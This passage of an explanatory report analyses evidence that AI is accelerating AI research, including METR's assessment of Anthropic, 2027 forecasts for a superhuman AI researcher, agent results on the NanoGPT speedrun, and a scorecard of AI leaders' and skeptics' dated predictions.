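| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the last row, a million AI researchers would get less than twice as much done as the original staff. The difference between the first row and the last is therefore crucial, but nobody knows which is closer to reality. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, consider the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could randomly vary how much labor and compute teams get, or more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

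More capable AI may also matter more than more AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. However much AI a company runs, the people doing the remaining tasks limit total research to:

maximum research = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labor alone, and the paper's calibration uses σ = 0.61. Unlimited AI can raise research output at most 5.9-fold if it can do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them. Running more copies of a model only moves a company closer to its current limit, while a model that can do new tasks raises the limit.

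### A first attempt to measure the loop

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to three quantities that somebody could in principle measure:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to software efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at one because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the finding that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. The middle term must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

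The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, the gain is about 9% per point, so the paper concludes that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. It adds that the gain per point has probably been rising.

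The 15% threshold is sensitive to the assumed growth in software efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while inputs triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 42%. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining whether the loop has already closed.

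A feedback loop can also run strongly for a while and then stall. Suppose two parts of a training program each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's compute to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills, such as optimizing algorithms, than in the broad skills that most jobs need.

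### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of what is happening inside an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published their conclusions on 5 November. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to him, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the history of software efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

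Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

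METR then tried to find the cause. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so that can't explain the change. It estimates that perhaps 80% of the present acceleration comes from using AI in research, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom contributes on its own, though METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more.

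METR also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, but its view changed several times as more data came in, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The acceleration is clearest in models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.7, and the newer models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the released models, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace.

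Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which ones depended on the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others to go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

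METR's independence makes the redactions easier to accept. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR read both the public and private versions of that report and contradicted Anthropic, concluding that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

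*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, lists several ways METR says it could be wrong. The acceleration may be smaller than it looks because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because other things at Anthropic improved too, or because the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be larger because some growth rates have recently risen again and AECI has sometimes understated practical gains. The METR staff on the project still disagree with one another.

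### What a doubling would require

To double the overall rate of progress, AI would have to more than double the rate of software progress, because it can't speed up the part that comes from buying chips. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 144-fold (12²). With physical compute still growing fourfold, software efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year (144/4) instead of threefold.

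That would be an extraordinary jump for a company whose AI mostly assists people, which is a good reason to take METR's reservations about AECI seriously. A smaller gain in efficiency would produce the same figures if Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, or if new training methods raise test scores more than general ability. But even at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times the earlier rate, software efficiency would have to grow more than sixfold a year on the same assumptions.

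Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

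In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the spring figure, taken literally, means that Anthropic would be as well off without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes it as very unlikely that AI helps that much.

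Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless argues that this increase implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple model with σ = 1, where coding always makes up a third of the work, eight times as much code yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. The result depends heavily on that share, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

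Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company judged that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models from 2025. This comparison is more relevant to the feedback loop than lines of code, because deciding what to try next is one of the tasks that could keep people in control of the pace.

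### From METR's estimate to a 2027 forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast substantially. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported in August that the forecasters' timelines had barely moved. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

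They call METR's report the largest single reason. They used it to estimate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). This speedup is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They then estimated the date of SAR in six ways.

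| Method | What it does | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate at which AI improves at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Extends the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's estimates of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
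| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assumes that software progress alone can become explosive | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

*Research taste* is skill at judging which experiments are worth running. The simple extrapolation assumes that this skill keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration. It gives July or September depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the model's other numbers.

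The third method uses Anthropic's ratings of its own research work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from the same data and got a similar answer. He projected that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027 and that close to full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

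The fourth method gives December 2027 if the productivity gains that staff report are accurate. If AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, the method gives July, because all the acceleration would have happened in the past year, making the recent trend steeper.

The last and most elaborate method uses the group's model, which simulates many futures with different assumptions about how AI research works. The forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of these, SAR arrived by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the median date moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly between May and November in the remaining simulations than in most of the first set.

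These methods agree more than six independent ones would, because they share much of their evidence. Several rely on what Anthropic or its staff say about their own work, and others start from METR's estimate. The filtered model also treats 1.7 as exact. METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI contribution of about 1.2 to 2.4 if AI again accounts for 80% of it. A contribution of 1.2 would remove much of the reason for the new forecast. When an observation has a 4% chance under a model, the model may also be wrong, and the futures that match the observation may be misleading. The group looked for its mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

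However, the forecasters are right that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the earlier CES example, raising research effort 1.7-fold with no extra compute requires 2.6 times as much labor if labor can easily substitute for compute, and 5.7 times as much if it can't. AI that already speeds up progress this much is well on the way to doing most of the research work.

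Others who expect rapid progress are less confident about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In May, before METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance in *Import AI 455* that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. According to METR's *Notes*, a simpler, eight-parameter model of Kwa's predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated around 2032. Kwa published it in February, so it doesn't reflect anything METR later saw at Anthropic.

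### Spending and one-time gains

An alternative explanation for the acceleration is that companies are spending much more on AI labor. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and once it is above 1% it can't grow 100-fold again. If something similar happened at Anthropic, part of the speedup came from a shift in resources that the company can make only once.

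The speedup can still be real, since AI is still doing the research. But a forecast that extends the trend has to account for the fact that, after the shift, AI labor can grow only through more chips, cheaper models or more capable ones. Better algorithms alone have cut the price of running a model of a given ability about threefold a year, which is fast but far slower than 100-fold in six months.

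An unusually large training run for Mythos Preview could also have produced a one-time gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that later models might then return to a slower trend. It also warns that Anthropic may optimize for its own internal tests, which would raise AECI more than Epoch's public index.

METR found that training compute didn't start growing faster and that three newer models have continued the trend that Mythos began. These findings address part of the problem, but the concern about the index itself remains because outsiders can't run their own tests on those three models.

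### What agents achieve on their own

AI agents working alone have so far contributed little on problems that people have already optimized well. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same total improvement. The agent makes more progress per dollar on a smaller budget, but it stops finding improvements sooner, so people are better value on a larger one.

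METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then started six agents from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let them run experiments continuously on four servers with H100 chips.

The agents had horizons between zero and $3,000 after more than $10,000 of total spending. $3,000 of human work yields a gain of only 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it retested their final programs. The models had kept changes that looked good only because training times vary by chance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR estimates that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

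METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the rest, so sending it back to the same tree gains little. People are slower but can reach higher apples. If this is right, running thousands of copies of today's agents won't replace human researchers, and a feedback loop needs models that can find new kinds of improvement.

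The agents did poorly when working without people, but Anthropic's staff said that most of their speedup came from AI assistance, so these results do not contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic. A researcher who chooses the direction and leaves the easy improvements to an agent may do much better than either alone. METR also considers its own setup inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, but it doubts that a better setup would raise the largest gains much.

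Some evidence already suggests that better systems can go further. By June, Recursive's automated system had beaten the Yale students' record by 3.7 seconds, a gain that would cost over $11,000 at METR's price for human work. But ideas are cheap to test in this contest. Testing a new way to pretrain a leading model can cost millions of dollars, so an AI doing that research would have to be good at choosing which few ideas to try.

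## What AI leaders predicted and what happened

The forecasts for 2027 rely partly on what AI companies report about themselves. The leaders of those companies have made dated predictions for years, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed.

In the table, a prediction counts as met if the event happened by the last date the speaker allowed, met late if it happened afterwards, and open if the date is still ahead. The table omits statements that are too vague to score. For example, Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2032 or 2038. Two years later he also told an interviewer that he now thought a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence" might happen, though he hadn't expected one a year earlier, according to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

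| Speaker | Date | Prediction, with the definition used | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973–78 | Missed, if he said it |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI, later defined as passing a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open |
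| Shane Legg | 2011, 2023 | Even odds of AI that does what people can typically do mentally | 2028 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | May 2022 | AGI, undefined | 2029 | Open |
| Jensen Huang | March 2024 | AI does well on every test that people take | 2029 | Open |
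| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | January 2025 | Agents "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Met late |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; met a year late inside Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open |
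| Eric Schmidt | July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians | July 2027 | Met |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Even odds of AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2029–30 | Open |
| Elon Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | Open |

### The older forecasts

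Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made his forecast in the book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. He and Allen Newell had already predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Computers eventually did both, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, nearly 30 years late, and on a strict reading of the prediction, the theorem took until 2026.

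In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said the reporter had misquoted him. The line appears in many histories of failed AI predictions, but it's poor evidence of what he believed.

Kurzweil has kept the same date, 2029, for more than 25 years. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. In the test, judges question people and a machine at length in writing, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. Marcus, who predicts no AGI by 2029, credited Kurzweil for sticking to his position. Kurzweil would already have a strong case if the bet were settled on ordinary conversation alone.

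Legg has been almost as consistent. He wrote in 2011 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he put the chance of it by then at 50%. Because he gave even odds, reaching the end of 2028 without AGI would not by itself prove the 2023 forecast wrong. The same is true of Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade, which he made after saying in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away.

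Huang's 2024 forecast depended unusually heavily on how he defined AGI. At Stanford, he said that if AGI meant doing well on every test that a person could be given, AI would achieve it in about five years. He has since announced that AGI is here, more than two years earlier than he forecast, but models still fall short on some tests, including tests of ordinary computer use.

Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2021, AI could match radiologists only on some narrow tasks, so he was wrong about the five years. The ten years have now also passed, and radiologists are in short supply. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores well-known predictions,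 marks the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton was predicting how well AI would read scans, and the number of radiologists could grow even if the software were excellent.

### Two forecasts by Altman

In January 2025, Altman said that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and change what companies produce. Taken literally, "may" makes the statement impossible to refute, but people in the industry treated it as a real forecast. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, soon promised that ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms, and that Axios summed this up as the year of AI agents. Newport thinks 2025 clearly didn't turn out that way.

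The prediction did not come true in 2025, but by October 2026 agents were doing nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. It therefore seems fairer to say the prediction was met late than that it was missed, at least for software. There is much less evidence from other kinds of work.

In October 2025, OpenAI publicly set a goal of building an AI research intern by September 2026, and Altman warned that the company might totally fail. OpenAI announced success on schedule, but only by its own judgment. The goal never specified how often the intern had to succeed, so a strict outside judge could reasonably have decided that OpenAI had not met it. The same plan also calls for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the same problem will come up again unless OpenAI says in advance what would count as failure.

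### Musk's moving dates

Musk has made more dated forecasts of superhuman AI than anyone else in the table, and they have moved in both directions.

| Date | Milestone | Deadline | Time left when he spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms people at everything | 2030–40 | 13 to 23 years |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | 5 years |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | up to 7½ years |
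| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | 21 months |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 1 to 2 years |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | AI will "beat all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

Musk told the New York Times in a 2020 interview that the time frame for AI becoming vastly smarter than humans was "less than five years from now", according to Swarajya's *Artificial Intelligence Will Be Vastly Smarter Than Humans Within Five Years* (2020). He said that things would then get "unstable or weird" but would not necessarily go to hell. When the five years ended in July 2025, the best models had just solved five of the six problems in a mathematics contest for high-school students. They were very good, but not vastly smarter than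 people in general.

In 2022 Musk gave a later date for AGI, writing of 2029, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) said this might be his most ridiculous prediction yet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (2022), Wadhwa and Marcus offered to bet $500,000 against it, and Musk didn't accept. His forecast now looks fairly cautious, since the AI Futures Project expects its Superhuman AI Researcher two years before his deadline.

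*Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk then brought the date forward to the end of 2025. He cited a stream of software breakthroughs and said the number of computers dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year. The same week, he said that AGI, if it meant an AI smarter than the smartest human, would probably come "next year, within two years" (Futurism, *Smarter Than Elon*), which gave a latest date of April 2026. When a Google product manager asked him the following month how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year."

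All of these deadlines passed. A few weeks before the end of 2025, Musk told staff at xAI, his AI company, that AGI might arrive in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025).

Musk's 2026 forecasts give an earlier date than his 2017 forecast but a later one than his April 2024 forecast. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* describes his September 2026 remark as another step forward, which is true relative to 2017, while Marcus is right that Musk has quietly pushed the date back since April 2024. In the 29 months between the forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026, the deadline moved back by 24 months, so the predicted wait shrank only from 21 months to 16. The later forecast also leaves out anything physical, which if anything should have made its milestone easier to reach.

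Elon Musk has also pushed back his forecast for when AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined. In April 2024 he expected this in about five years. In July 2026 he gave roughly the same answer in an interview described in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

Musk's 2029 date is still open, so Electrek goes too far in writing that he has been wrong every single time about AI breakthroughs. Musk would probably say that this is also too harsh on his 2024 forecast, because he declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, which would make him less than a year late. But that summer he still expected AI to take until the end of 2027 to do everything digital at a superhuman level, and no result since then has shown that it does.

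Marcus thinks the forecasts serve to raise the share price of Musk's companies, and Gizmodo says they help bring in investment. Neither can show what Musk believes, and a sincere optimist would have the same record. The forecasts can be scored without knowing his motive. Since 2020, every short deadline of his that has come due has so far passed without a general superhuman AI.

Amodei's dates have also moved, though less. In August 2023 he said on a podcast that an AI resembling a generally well-educated person might be two or three years away. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, which was again about two years away. But the milestone was now much harder, because the AI had to match a Nobel Prize winner in most fields rather than an educated person. The first forecast had arguably come true by mid-2026, at least for conversations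 of up to an hour, and the second has a few months left.

### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first prediction was for June to September 2025, and the second was for March 2026.

Amodei did not limit his forecast to any particular group's code, and The Information took it to cover all code when it revisited the forecast after the six months had passed. Kelly, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development*, judged that it was nowhere near coming true. No one counts all the code that programmers write, but the available figures make it very likely that the forecast was wrong. In January 2026, four months after the deadline, AI wrote about 30% of the code at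 companies outside the leading AI labs, according to Fortune (2026).

In October 2025 Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast, which had originally covered everyone's code. He said it was now true within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When his interviewer, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it applied to many teams but not uniformly.

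Anthropic eventually reached the 90% share that Amodei had forecast. Fortune reported that the company put its overall share at 70% to 90% in January 2026. Its October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This was 18 months after the forecast, three times the longest wait Amodei had allowed, and Anthropic builds the tools and has every reason to use them. Boris Cherny, who leads the team behind Claude Code, predicted in January that most of the industry would see similar numbers "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. He gave no date, so his prediction can't be scored.

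Even when the percentage of code written by AI is accurate, it makes AI's contribution look larger than it is. The percentage usually counts code that ends up in a company's repositories, where it keeps its programs. AI makes code easy to produce, so people can add a lot that they would not otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research argued in autumn 2025 that a 90% share would mean far less than a tenfold gain in engineers' productivity, and probably less than twofold, because much of the extra code has very little value.

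Even if AI writes 90% of the code, people could be writing more by hand than ever, so that share can't show how much of their work AI has taken over. According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote a tenth of that themselves, they would be typing over 4.5 times as much code as before. They surely weren't typing that much, but a 90% AI share would be compatible with it.

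### Schmidt and mathematics

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, described what he calls the San Francisco Consensus, a set of beliefs that he says most leaders in Silicon Valley share. The broad version, which he presented in Paris on 9 July, is that AI will transform every aspect of human activity within three to six years (Sadki, 2025, *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*). The six years end in 2031, so the prediction cannot be judged wrong before then.

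A week later, Eric Schmidt made a narrower forecast on the *Moonshots* podcast. He said AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one to two years, according to the podcast's summary (Moonshots, 2025). "This math thing is going to happen," he said. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd's October 2026 review.

Many people agreed with Marcus at the time. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that four years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had jumped up and down because a model scored 55% on a set of word problems on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalls a conference where 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought that scaled-up language models could never solve open research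 problems.

The models succeeded at the Mathematical Olympiad in the same month as Schmidt's podcast, but Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so this didn't settle the matter. Nine months later, in April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described AI as a useful research tool that hadn't yet produced a major breakthrough.

The breakthroughs came within months. In May a model at OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Marcus wrote in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that the result was impressive but called for skepticism. He relayed Cal Newport's points that the model had searched more persistently than a human could for a counterexample that people hadn't seriously looked for, because most of them believed the conjecture, and that professional mathematicians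 then had to find the important part in a long transcript and turn it into a readable proof. Newport expected the field to move toward smaller, cheaper models tuned for mathematics and surrounded by more elaborate software.

On 19 July, just over a year after Schmidt's podcast, Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when one can reverse a certain kind of algebraic formula. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians in London woke up the next morning to find the result already verified.

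In August OpenAI published ten more results, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. Finding all ten took about $2,000 of computing at the company's list prices. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company had also tried other major problems and failed, and that there were sadly no Millennium Prize problems yet. The solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, followed a few weeks later, in September.

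The October release contradicted Newport's forecast about smaller models. A single large model, mostly working from one prompt per problem, attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, averaging three hours of computing per solution. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that, by one count, these included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, 16 months after the podcast.

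By the rules used here, Schmidt's forecast was met eight months before its deadline. Someone could still object that world-class mathematicians also develop theories and decide which questions are worth asking, whereas people chose the 4,000 problems for the model, and it made no progress on more than nine-tenths of them. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. Their complaint was about AI's effect on mathematics, which implies that they considered its abilities real.

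Schmidt's forecast was easier to fulfill than Amodei's for two reasons. Computers can check proofs, so companies could train models on mathematics very effectively. Also, a theorem needs to be proved only once, by one model at one company, whereas AI would write 90% of the world's code only if millions of programmers changed their habits.

### How the skeptics did

Skeptics also make predictions, usually about what AI won't do. Marcus has made more of these with clear deadlines than anyone else, which is to his credit, so most of the entries in this table are his. Musk has so many entries in the first table for the same reason.

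| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | May 2022 | Tesla won't ship cars that drive themselves everywhere | End of 2023 | Right |
| Gary Marcus | May 2022 | AI will fail at least three of five tasks | 2029 | Open, with one task nearly lost |
| Gary Marcus | April 2024 | No AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Right |
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Human-level AI is about a decade away | About 2034 | Open |
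| Gary Marcus | Late 2024 | AI won't manage eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Gary Marcus | After July 2025 | Schmidt's forecast on mathematics is fantasy | July 2027 | Wrong |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that really work are a decade away | About 2035 | Open, though he soon changed his mind |

Marcus's two correct forecasts were both replies to Musk. In 2022 he said he could "absolutely guarantee" that there would be no fully self-driving Teslas that year or the next. In April 2024 he offered to bet $1 million that AI wouldn't be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk answered neither offer. Marcus deserves credit for both forecasts, but betting against an extreme claim with a short deadline is easy. Predicting which particular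 things AI will fail at takes more knowledge, and Marcus was wrong about mathematics, where he disagreed with an AI leader about something specific.

The five tasks are a better test of his understanding. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to:

1. watch a movie and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
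2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably build bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check

He wins unless AI can do at least three, and in 2024 he added that a single system has to do them all.

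He ranked the proof task among those that require the most expertise, and it is the one he is closest to being wrong about. OpenAI's model converted each of its ten August results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. AI had helped to produce these proofs, and "arbitrary proofs from the literature" is a wider category, but it would be surprising if his prediction about proofs held until 2029.

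Marcus's prediction about the cook looks much safer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told him that no humanoid robot now in use is anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. The bet will then depend on movies, novels and long programs, where models are already capable and the dispute will be over what "reliably" means.

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that AI had solved approximately none of the ten tasks he had set with Miles Brundage. That claim was harder to defend by the end of November, because the tasks include converting proofs.

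A claim without a deadline can still become outdated quickly. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026), published in August, judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", at least in the short term. It cited Claude's published attempt at the Riemann hypothesis as one illustration of both their abilities and their limits. Three months later the attempt had become a proof, a result for which the essay would have left readers badly prepared. The essay isn't in the table because it gave no deadline.

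Comparing AI leaders with skeptics before their deadlines have passed is misleading. A prediction that AI will do something by a certain date can be proved right early but proved wrong only at the deadline, while the reverse is true of a prediction that it won't. If we counted only the 2029 forecasts settled so far, every optimist would be right and every skeptic wrong. Marcus's five tasks and Musk's prediction share a 2029 deadline, so they can't be fairly compared until then.

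### Two scorecards that disagree

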